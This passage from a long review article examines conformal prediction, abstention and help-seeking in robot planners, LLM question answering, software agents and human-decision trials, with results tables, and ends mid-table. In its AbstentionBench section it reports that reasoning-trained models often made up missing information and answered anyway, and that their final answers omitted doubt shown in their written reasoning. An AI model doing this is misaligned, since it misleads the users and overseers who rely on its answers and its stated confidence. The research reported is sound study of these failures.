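The tests also measured how often the prediction set matched the full list of valid options. If the user wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the robot is right to ask, but it should not have included the apple.

Their own planner is meant to improve the language model's reasoning before any calibration. For each of 400 training tasks, a person marks the valid options and the language model writes an explanation of why they are valid. Given a new instruction, the planner adds the explanations from the three most similar tasks to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new case in the same style. In the *direct* version, the model then lists the options it considers valid. In the *conformal* version, the planner scores the letters and applies a calibrated cut-off, as KnowNo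 does.

Liang and colleagues tested both versions on 200 kitchen instructions with added hazards, such as plastic trays and ovens. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, and set a target of 85% for the conformal methods. No robot moved in these tests, and "success" means only that the set contained the action the user intended.

| Planner | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate | Set exactly right |
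|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Model lists options, no explanations | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

KnowNo roughly met its target, but it asked for help on about half of the perfectly clear instructions. When its prediction set held a single option, that option was wrong 35.3% of the time, compared with 30% in the earlier constructed example. The measured rate rests on at most 45 cases, so it could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. The theorem permits such a rate, since with questions on 77.5% of cases, 85% coverage would allow an over-step rate of up to about two thirds.

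The second row casts some doubt on the benefit of conformal prediction. Just asking GPT-4 Turbo to list the plausible options gave nearly the same success rate as KnowNo and about the same over-step rate, with hardly any over-asking. This uncalibrated method had been the worst in the 2023 tests on PaLM-2L. On GPT-3.5, Liang and colleagues found that it had a success rate of 69.5%, against 84.5% for KnowNo. Switching to GPT-4 Turbo raised the uncalibrated method's success rate by 13 points. KnowNo's success rate stayed the same, but its help rate fell from 94.0% to 77.5%.

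On a collection made up only of dangerous situations, however, the uncalibrated methods' success with GPT-4 Turbo dropped to between 45% and 55%, while KnowNo stayed at 83% and the direct introspective planner managed 93%. KnowNo's coverage held up even though the theorem gives no specific guarantee for this kind of case. But 64% of its sets in these situations contained an unsafe option, so a hurried user would often have seen something like the metal bowl offered as a reasonable choice.

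### What the guarantee costs

Liang and colleagues present the gap between their two versions, 96.5% against 87.5%, as a trade-off in which conformal prediction guarantees success but is more conservative. "Conservative" doesn't quite fit, because the conformal version asked for help less often than the direct one, 63.0% against 67.5%, and was wrong far more often when it acted alone. It asked about some clear instructions and failed to ask about some vague ones.

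Part of the gap comes from the choice of an 85% target, because a conformal planner makes as many errors as the target permits if that allows smaller sets. A fairer comparison would set the target at 96.5% and count the extra questions.

The scoring method probably explains more of it. In the direct version, the model can name two valid options without choosing between them, whereas in the conformal version it has to divide a total score of 1 among the options. If both the top and the middle drawer are possible, the model might score them 0.88 and 0.10, and a cut-off of 0.15 would remove the middle drawer. The robot then acts without asking for help, although the model had identified both possibilities. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the options as mutually exclusive. They tried to fix this by asking the model, for every possible combination of options, whether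 it was the complete list of valid ones. This produced very cautious sets and performed worse than the simple version.

It is also misleading to say that the direct planner has no guarantee. It succeeded on 193 of 200 test cases. If new cases come from the same source, an ordinary binomial calculation puts its true success rate at 93% or more, with 95% confidence. That is a statistical guarantee of the same kind as KnowNo's, under much the same assumption, and it is for a higher rate. (It would be too optimistic if the developers had adjusted their prompts after looking at the test cases.)

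The conformal step lets users set a target success rate. A hospital that wants 99% can set KnowNo to 99% and accept the extra questions, but the direct planner has no such setting. The setting is most useful when the model is weak, as GPT-3.5 was, because an uncalibrated method can then fall far short of the desired rate without anyone having chosen that. With a strong model, these results suggest getting the reasoning right first and measuring it on a good test set. The introspective planner is also inexpensive. Running the kitchen test on GPT-4 Turbo cost $9.80 with the direct version and $4.80 with KnowNo.

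Liang and colleagues warn that their method in *Introspective planning* cannot tell different types of uncertainty apart, which makes them wary of using it where safety is critical. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, nonetheless credits the method with separating ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty.

### Training a planner to ask less

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, whose loss penalises wrong actions that pass the cut-off, also aims to reduce the number of questions. They tested it on Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, in a simulated six-by-six grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Missions were of the form "put the yellow ball next to the red key", and at each step the model chose among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing.

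At a target of 95%, the original model was so poor that its sets always contained all six actions, and it needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7%. The new loss cut it further to 9.7% and raised the share of missions the planner finished without asking a question from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both fine-tuned versions covered 98.7% of missions. Most of the drop in the help rate came from teaching the model the task, and the conformal part of the training contributed 3 points.

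At a target coverage of 85%, the new loss reduced the help rate to 1.0%, and coverage was still 97%. With 400 calibration missions and no tied scores, coverage should average very close to 85%. Many tied scores or a special rule for empty sets could explain the excess.

Wang and colleagues also tested the planner, without recalibrating it, on a different, smaller grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars. Over 80 missions it asked for help at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and coverage was 98.1%. The theorem does not guarantee coverage after such a change, so the result is encouraging, but it covers only one new environment. They then demonstrated some of the plans on a small wheeled robot in a miniature street.

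The missions in this experiment all made clear which ball to put next to which key, and the planner asked for help only because it was bad at finding routes. A conventional search program could plan these routes without help. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove questions caused by poor planning ability, but it didn't test questions about what the user wants.

### When the robot cannot do what the user wants

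A robot may be unsure what the user means, or it may understand the request but be unable to carry it out. Asking the user a question helps only in the first case. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system designed to distinguish the two, which addresses part of the gap between plans and completed tasks in KnowNo's kitchen tests.

Their options come from the arm instead of from a language model's imagination. The arm's control program, which learned from 100 demonstrations, proposes ten possible movements. A second model predicts what the cameras would see during each of them. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, then describes each prediction in words, for example that the robot puts the block into the right-hand hole. The system merges duplicate descriptions, adds "none of the above" and builds a conformal set as before. The response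 depends on what the set contains:

| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | The robot carries it out |
| Two or more options | The robot asks what the user meant |
| Only "none of the above" | A person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction |

Raw confidence scores worked badly here. Suppose the user says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model is almost certain that the right-hand hole is correct, perhaps because nothing in the list suggests otherwise. Yuan and colleagues make it consider first what the user might mean:

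score of an option = sum over possible meanings of P(meaning) × P(option is right, given that meaning)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the user being right-handed, the right-hand hole scores 0.85. If she is left-handed, none of the ten movements works, so "none of the above" scores 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.10, both options are in the set, so the robot asks which hand she uses. If she answers "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests hands-on help.

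Yuan and colleagues also require the set to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo requires at least one. A robot using KnowNo may therefore fetch a Coke without mentioning the Sprite. The stricter requirement stops the robot from guessing at an unstated wish, but it also makes the robot question users who would have been happy with either drink.

They tested the system in simulation and on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a table leg into one of two holes. There were 80 calibration cases for a target of 85%. For the cup, with 20 vague instructions, the results were as follows:

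| System | Succeeded | Rightly sought help | Acted wrongly | Sought help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system without calibration | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| With calibration and questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Calibration and questions together cut wrong actions from eight trials to two. In another five trials, the robot correctly recognised that it could not do the job. After the robot learned from the corrections, it succeeded more often, but it no longer asked for help in any of the trials it failed, and wrong actions rose from two to four. With 20 trials, this may be chance. It is still worth watching for, because people are most likely to stop supervising a robot that has become more capable and stopped asking for help.

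The system also needed little hands-on correction. In the cup task, a person controlled the arm for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the arm called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. For the table leg, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These figures favour a system that asks questions, because they count each question as one time step. They also favour the method that relies on a person watching throughout, because they leave out her attention.

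Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one does not extend to the finished task, though it covers a later stage. It assumes that the predicted pictures match what would happen and that the descriptions are right. Results fell slightly below the target in the simulation and with the table leg, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

Yuan and colleagues also invented their users, writing the instructions and pairing them with intentions such as "left" or "dirty (right)". They drew the test instructions at random from the list they had used for calibration, but real users will phrase instructions in ways that are not on that list.

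### Other recent robots

A robot system can ask another model for help instead of a person. *DROM* (2026) describes a system that controls a robot arm through spoken or written requests. A small, fast model matches each request to one of the arm's skills. If the conformal set contains exactly one skill, the system treats the match as certain and sends it straight to the arm. If the set is empty or contains several skills, the system sends the request to a large language model, as it did for 520 of 750 test requests (69%). Accuracy on the certain matches fell to 86.5% when the test included requests with several steps, which the small model cannot handle. A new type of request can therefore be treated as certain and never reach the larger model. The arrangement saves computing time, but the system does not ask the user even when the larger model also misunderstands the request.

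*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) handles requests such as "I'm thirsty" by having the robot search the room for suitable objects. It reports planning success above 80% in simulated and real settings. Searching is often better than asking because it requires nothing from the user and can show whether there is a drink in the room, though not whether the user wants tea or juice.

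*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested models that predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of a movement, so that a nearby robot can help or stay out of the way. When a model ranked the likely actions better, its estimates of its own uncertainty were not necessarily more reliable, so better predictions do not automatically make a robot better at asking for help.

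*CLARA* (2026) adds clarifying questions to vision-language models that receive vague commands. Without clarification, the models tended to be overconfident in their interpretations and often produced something far from what the person wanted. In a user study, the visual results after clarification matched people's intentions better. *CLARA* leaves tests on robots in real surroundings to future work.

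## Tests on language models and software agents

Robot planners that use conformal prediction choose from a short list of options and use the language model's scores for them. A system that answers questions in open text has no such list and can word the same correct answer in many ways, so a method for abstaining needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Many companies also sell access to a model without revealing the probabilities it assigns to words. If the model works as an *agent*, a program that takes a series of actions such as searching, running code or editing files, its earlier actions affect the cases it faces later.

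### Counting answers that agree

Asking the model the same question several times can avoid both the wording problem and the problem of hidden probabilities. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) took the default answer of Google's Gemini Pro, sampled ten more answers with some randomness, and had the model judge how many of the ten matched the first. If too few matched, the system answered "I don't know".

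They set the cut-off with conformal risk control. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention, so the method limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. As with coverage, the error rate among the answers given can be higher. For example, if the system answers half of the questions and gets 10% of all questions wrong, 20% of its answers are wrong.

One test used 4,000 puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, given what witnesses saw. Gemini's answers were often long. With a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. When the score was the probability of the answer's text, it abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. Scoring whole sentences caused the same problem in robot planners, because such scores penalise length. On trivia questions with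 short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

Agreement does not help if the model gives the same wrong answer eleven times, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. The matching can also go wrong. Of 100 puzzle answers they checked by hand, a standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45. Having the model rate the similarity, with a calibrated cut-off, reduced this to 4. Even then, under their guarantee the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured 6.5%, and 11.5% would be over the limit.

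Someone also has to define when two answers match. Suppose a model is asked several times to name a European capital and gives a different one each time. The system abstains if only answers with the same meaning match, but if equally correct answers match, it has perfect agreement and can give any of them.

### Reading doubt from inside the model

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that users need to know how often the answers they receive are correct. Their system abstains when its uncertainty score is too high. In the basic version, the score is *perplexity*, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it generated. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

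The user chooses a, the share of questions the system should answer, and the usual rank argument gives a cut-off at which it answers at least that share of new questions. This alone promises nothing about accuracy, so Xu and colleagues add a bound on the probability that a given answer is correct:

b / (a + 1/(n + 1)) × c / n

where n is the number of calibration answers, c is how many of them are correct, and b is roughly the share of the correct ones that pass the cut-off. Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets 600 right, and the user wants half of all questions answered. If 400 of the 600 correct answers pass, the bound is 79.8%. Simple counting gives almost the same figure, since 400 of the 500 answers that pass are correct.

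The bound is less reliable than a coverage guarantee because it treats c/n as the model's true accuracy. With 999 questions, that estimate can easily be off by 3 points. A binomial calculation on the same 400 out of 500 gives a lower bound of about 77%, with 95% confidence.

Abstaining improves accuracy more when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. To improve this separation, Xu and colleagues use signals from the network's MLP blocks, which seem to hold most of its factual knowledge. In each layer, they measure how much these blocks contribute to the model's internal representation of the text and how far they turn its direction. They also measure how close that direction is to the typical one for questions the model got right, and to the typical one for questions it got wrong. A separate classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, combines these signals with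 the original probabilities to produce a new confidence for each token.

They tested this on three small open models and six collections of questions. The table shows, for Gemma-3-4B, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, where 0.50 is no better than a coin flip:

| Questions | Perplexity | Best earlier method | With internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
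| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Web searches (Natural Questions) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The gain is large for misconceptions and mathematics and small for the other two. On average, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct, the highest share among the methods compared.

The method also needs a lot of labelled data. It uses eight of every ten labelled questions to build the score and only one for conformal calibration. It needs access to the network's internals, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

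An answer counts as correct here if a program finds that it matches the reference answer, or if the program finds a mismatch but GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agree that the answer is right. The models do not recheck answers that the program has accepted, so their review can only raise the measured accuracy.

### Debating before acting

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities for the options. It then looks up past debates that had reached a similar state, meaning a similar top probability and a similar lead over the runner-up. From these it computes a cautious estimate of the chance that the current answer is right:

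share of similar debates with the right answer − allowance for imperfect similarity − allowance for chance

The system acts as soon as the estimate reaches a required level. If the estimate is still below that level after the last round, the system sends the question to a person.

The method keeps the share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong within a limit that the user sets. From that limit, Wang and colleagues subtract 0.03 to allow for an unlucky calibration set and 0.02 to allow for relevant information that the two numbers leave out. The required level is 1 minus the remainder. The 0.02 is an assumption that they do not prove, though they offer checks that can reveal when it is badly wrong.

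The allowance for chance makes small budgets unusable. With the paper's settings, it is √(log 400 / (2k)) for k similar debates, or 0.077 at the largest k used, 512. Even if all 512 debates had the right answer, the estimate could not exceed 0.923, so the system would never act with a budget below about 13%.

| Questions | Errors if it always answers after four rounds | Budget | Questions it acted on | Right when it acted |
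|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

Deferring raised accuracy on the remaining questions in every row, for example from about 76% to 88.9% on LogiQA. But a system that never defers would also have met every budget, because its error rate is below all of them. Wang and colleagues stress that their method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four collections, but they had picked each budget so that the method would use at most 10% of it on training data, which mostly explains the low figure. They describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as a sign of too little evidence, not as safe settings for real use.

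They also compared their method with a plain cut-off on the averaged top probability, tuned to act as often as their method. On the first four collections, the plain cut-off's accuracy was within half a point of theirs, and a cut-off on a learned score did up to 1.6 points better. They say the benefit of their method is turning a declared budget into a rule before deployment. But a developer can also tune a plain cut-off on labelled questions before deployment, and with budgets this loose the theorem adds little.

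When models debate a question, their agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that models with similar training can agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Questions that should not get a definite answer

All the questions in these three tests have a recorded correct answer, and the systems abstain because they might get it wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise questions that nobody should answer outright. Its example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not given.

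The test uses 20 collections with more than 35,000 such questions, sorted into six kinds: those with no known answer, with a false premise, about events too recent for the model, with missing context, with unclear intent, and with answers that depend on a personal viewpoint. The collections include moral dilemmas, so the test covers both underspecified and value-laden requests. The bound on errors from conformal abstention does not apply here, because the models answered as they normally would.

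Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they came from, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. Their abstention fell by 24% on average. They often made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

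Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training weakens abstention. In one family of models whose developers had published every stage, abstention got worse at the stage that rewards answers a program can check. Such a reward does not encourage a model to report that a problem is missing a number. The written reasoning often contained doubt that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system that measures only the final answer can therefore miss doubt in the written reasoning. But searching the reasoning for doubt also flags questions that the model should answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with few false alarms.

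(Another model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.)

The test covered models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and the first DeepSeek R1 models. Companies have since released several generations of successors, so the scores describe only models from that period. The suspected cause could persist wherever training still rewards only checkable answers, but confirming this would require a new test.

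In the benchmark, the correct response to all six kinds of question is to withhold a definite answer, and a caveat can be enough. This hides differences in what the system should do next. It can ask the dog's owner for the weight, while a web search may be enough for an event after the model's training. If a user asks whether to throw away her father's letters, "it depends on your family" would count as a success, but it would not help her decide. The rule that a model should not take sides in a moral dilemma is also a value judgement by the benchmark's designers.

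### When one action leads to the next

Calibrated confidence at each step of an agent's task is not enough to calculate how likely the whole task is to succeed, because it doesn't show how errors at different steps are connected. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves this with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single flip of a fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step instead needs heads and the other tails, the confidences are the same but the task never succeeds.

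A developer can treat a software agent's whole run as one case to keep the cases exchangeable, as KnowNo does with a plan, but each calibration case may then take dozens of actions. Actions are also harder to match than answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Deleting a file and moving it to the recycle bin both remove it from the folder, but only the move is easy to undo.

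The paper combines a survey with an experiment that recorded four models working on three kinds of task, in runs of up to 50 steps. At several checkpoints in each run, it compared the agent's confidence with the eventual success rate of the runs that reached that checkpoint. The agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Errors at different steps of the same run were also related.

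Averaging over all the checkpoints hid overconfidence late in the runs. Suppose an agent always states a 0.7 probability of success. Of the runs measured at an early checkpoint, 80% eventually succeed, but of those that last to step 40, only 40% do. If three quarters of the measurements come from the early checkpoint, the average success rate is 70% and the agent seems perfectly calibrated. Someone relying on the stated probability to decide whether to interrupt the agent at step 40 would overestimate its chance of success by 30 percentage points.

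The experiment scores each run by whether the task succeeded, so it tests doubts about an outcome that can be checked. The survey recommends deciding when to interrupt an agent by estimating how much intervening now would improve the result. This estimate is close to the value of support that Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues use.

### How much review an agent needs

In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, argue that an agent's success rate is not enough to determine whether a business can use it. The business also needs to know whether the agent and its human reviewers together reach a required level of reliability, how much reviewing that takes, and what it costs.

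Their procedure has three stages. First, the business defines success for its own work, which can include using the right evidence and following the rules as well as reaching the right result. The evaluators then run the agent on sample cases and find the cheapest review policy that meets the target. Finally, they test that policy unchanged on new cases, and the agent qualifies only if the results give statistical evidence that the target is met. The evaluators can compare policies on saved runs if a person only accepts or rejects finished work. If a person can step in partway through, the evaluators have to run or simulate the agent again, because the intervention changes what it does next.

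One test used 750 audits of patient records and 16 agent systems. One audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes, no, "indeterminate" for lack of data, or "indeterminate" because the case is medically ambiguous. Each case has a recorded verdict to check the answer against, and that verdict can be "indeterminate".

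Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. These scores combine the indeterminate cases with the rest, so they do not show whether newer models have become better at abstaining.

Both review rates are surprisingly high. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy to 76% on average. Part of the difference is probably due to having to show that accuracy meets the target on a limited number of new cases, which requires a margin above it. A 76% target is also modest for clinical work, and a higher one would normally require more review.

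### Recalibrating after an update

The two audit systems had almost the same accuracy but needed very different amounts of review, so a developer who replaces one model with another of similar accuracy can't assume that the old cut-off still works. To prove their bound, Xu and colleagues assume one fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Updating the model breaks that assumption even if the users and their questions stay the same.

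A more accurate model can make the system less reliable. Suppose the old model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and 500 of its answers pass the confidence cut-off, of which 450 are right. The new model gets 750 right but gives higher confidence scores, so 800 answers pass, of which 680 are right. The error rate among the answers given rises from 10% to 15%.

To recalibrate, the developer has to run the calibration questions through the new model, mark its answers and compute a new cut-off. A program can do this for multiple-choice questions. Open answers need matching again, and if the new model words its answers differently, somebody should repeat the check by hand. The method based on internal signals also needs a new classifier, because the internal representations have changed. In the debate system, updating any of the three models makes the stored debates out of date. These experiments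 used the same models for calibration and testing, so it is unclear how far error rates would drift if a developer skipped these steps.

The calibration questions must also be new to the updated model, but public benchmark questions often end up in training data. A private set of questions reduces this risk, as long as the company that trains the model does not keep what its customers send and train on it.

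## Controlled experiments with the people who are asked

KnowNo's completion guarantee assumes that a person who sees the right option in a list will pick it. Learning to defer allows for expert mistakes but assumes they occur at the same rate as in the training records. Several research groups have tested people in these roles, mostly paid online participants, and neither assumption has held up well.

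### Conformal sets against lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people, each of whom did one of three tasks. In the first, participants saw a photo of a household object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose its name from 20 options. In the second, they read a Reddit comment and chose one of ten labels for its emotion. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia with a name highlighted and chose what kind of thing it referred to, such as an athlete, a company or a body of water.

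For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a model's three most likely options, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the lists of three contained the correct answer and calibrated the conformal sets to the same rate. Participants saw this rate next to the options, but no ranking or confidence scores, and they could still choose an answer outside the set. They had 20 practice cases, learned the correct answer after every response, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

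| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Effect on accuracy, three options vs no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect on accuracy, conformal sets vs no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect on accuracy, conformal sets vs three options | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

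The effects are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. All are statistically significant except the effect of 0.3. For the emotions, an effect of 0.4 corresponded to 59.1% correct answers with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three options, even though the lists of three contained the correct label slightly more often in the test.

People with conformal sets were clearly faster than both other groups only on the names task, with an effect size of 0.9 in each comparison. The differences on the other two tasks were not significant, and on the emotions task the people without help had the shortest average time.

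(There were two departures from the registered plan. The researchers replaced a collection of Twitter posts with the Wikipedia sentences, because many of the posts were not in English, and they used a simpler statistical test than they had announced.)

So conformal sets helped people more than fixed lists did. But the same trial counts against the completion guarantee. If participants had always recognised the right emotion when it was in the set, they would have been right at least 91.8% of the time, but they were right 59.1% of the time. In about a third of cases, the right label was in the set and the participant chose something else. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so bringing in a person lowered accuracy by 8 points. The model alone also did better than people with its help on the names, while all three groups of people did better than the model on the objects.

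Part of the problem is how the emotion task defined a right answer. Cresswell and colleagues kept only comments with a single recorded emotion and counted every other choice as wrong. One comment tells somebody they are right, calls the matter relatable and hopes everything is OK. Its prediction set was admiration, approval and optimism, and the recorded answer was optimism. A participant who chose approval got no credit, though many readers would agree with that choice. The model had trained on other comments from the same collection, so some of its advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits.

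Participants in the trial also saw every case, including those where the set contained a single option, which is where the sets improved accuracy most. A robot that asks for help would bring a person only the other cases, where the sets helped less and people did worse even without the sets. The measured benefit is therefore probably larger than the benefit to someone who answers a robot's questions.

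Singletons also seem to explain why the quality of the model matters. In a further test with 150 people, the researchers gave some of them conformal sets that were larger than necessary, with an average size of 2.77 instead of 2.49, and accuracy on the emotions fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of the same size from either method, but the less efficient method produced fewer singletons. Replacing the object model with a weaker one, which was right 61.1% of the time, also removed much of the benefit of conformal sets. On some kinds of object that were hard for the model, including batteries and buckets, people who had its help did worse than people who didn't.

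Participants chose answers from the conformal sets about as often as the sets contained the correct label, for example in 92% of cases when labelling emotions. This match reflects well-judged trust only if people went outside the set when it lacked the correct label. Someone who ignored the set on a random 8% of comments would have the same rate and gain nothing from doing so.

### Making people choose from the set

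*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should be allowed to choose answers outside the prediction set. In the experiment, 2,751 people sorted noisy photos into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any category.

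The strict version gave higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive miss rates. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. The result is surprising because a strict system forces an error whenever the set leaves out the label. But people with a free choice can also make errors by choosing outside a set that contains the label. Suppose the set contains the label for 950 of 1,000 photos. With a free choice, people might answer 20 of the other 50 correctly. If they also choose outside the set on 60 of the 950, and would have been right on 45 of those had they stayed within it, they get 25 fewer right answers overall than with the strict version.

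The experiment also offers a different way to choose ε. A developer can look for the threshold at which people are most accurate, instead of fixing a coverage rate in advance. Accuracy suffers when sets are too large to choose from easily or so small that they often omit the correct label. With 120 calibration photos there are only 120 thresholds to consider, but testing each one on people would take many answers.

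Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search by assuming that somebody who finds the right category in a set of six would also have found it in any smaller set that contains it, and that somebody who misses it would also have missed it in a larger set. Each answer then settles the outcome for at least half of the thresholds still in question, so about seven answers give a result for all 120. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person cannot answer the same question twice as if for the first time. But it implies that people should do better on average with smaller sets that contain the right category, and they did, except on very easy photos.

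The case for the strict version is weaker when a wrong choice does damage. KnowNo lets the person halt the robot if the right action is missing from the options. A strict version would make her pick one of the wrong actions, such as the one with the metal bowl or the one with the waste bin.

Even in photo sorting, higher average accuracy can hide harm to people who would have done better alone. If the sets leave out the correct label in 5% of cases, and people on their own would have been right on 76% of those, the strict system turns 3.8% of all answers from right to wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to keep the frequency of such cases below a limit the user sets. On answers from two experiments with people, they found a trade-off between limiting this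 harm and accuracy, so a developer who wants the highest average accuracy has to accept that the system will sometimes overrule a person who was right.

### Sets against probabilities

In the trial with lists of three, neither kind of list came with confidence scores. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) set a harder test by comparing conformal sets with predictions that did have scores. Its 600 participants labelled 16 photos each, choosing from a very large range of labels. One group had no help, another saw the model's top prediction with its softmax score, a third saw the top ten with their scores, and a fourth saw a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%.

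On ordinary photos, the sets did not beat the predictions with scores, and in some comparisons they did worse. The model was well calibrated on these photos, so the result fits Hullman and colleagues' argument for preferring calibrated probabilities to sets. Hullman worked on both papers. Sets can also be unwieldy when there are many possible labels. About one in six ordinary photos in the researchers' pool had a set with more than 15 options.

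The order changed on photos that the researchers had degraded with heavy blur, snow or frost, where people with sets were more accurate than people with scores, especially when the sets were small. The model's scores became misleading on these photos, and its top ten contained the correct label less often. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, but the sets grew as the photos got harder, and their coverage stayed good.

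The two experiments suggest that a developer with well-calibrated scores should show them, and that sets are most useful as protection when the scores might be wrong. But that protection depended on the sets growing enough to make up for the spoiled photos, which no theorem guarantees. Participants also did not notice the difference in usefulness. When the researchers asked them what they would pay for their display in a repeat of the task, they offered roughly the same for each kind and, if anything, too little for the sets.

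### Unequal gains between groups

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found signs that calibrating each group separately to give them all equal coverage makes the results less fair once a person uses the prediction sets. Many researchers have treated equal coverage as the fair standard.

The study recruited 600 people for three new tasks. Participants guessed someone's occupation from a photo shown for one second, guessed it from a short biography, or identified the emotion in an actor's voice. The people in the photos, biographies and recordings were divided into groups by age in the first task and by gender in the other two. Some participants worked alone. Others saw ordinary conformal sets, conformal sets with equal coverage for each group, or sets from a method that fixes their average size instead of their coverage.

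The researchers measured the benefit by the change in the odds of a right answer. With equal coverage, for example, the odds were 37% higher for photos of younger people and 9% lower for photos of older people than among participants who had no help. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, accuracy would rise to 58% on the photos of younger people and fall to 48% on those of older people. Dividing 1.37 by 0.91 gives a ratio of 1.51 between the groups, where 1 would mean equal benefit.

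| Largest ratio between groups | Fixed average size | Ordinary conformal | Equal coverage |
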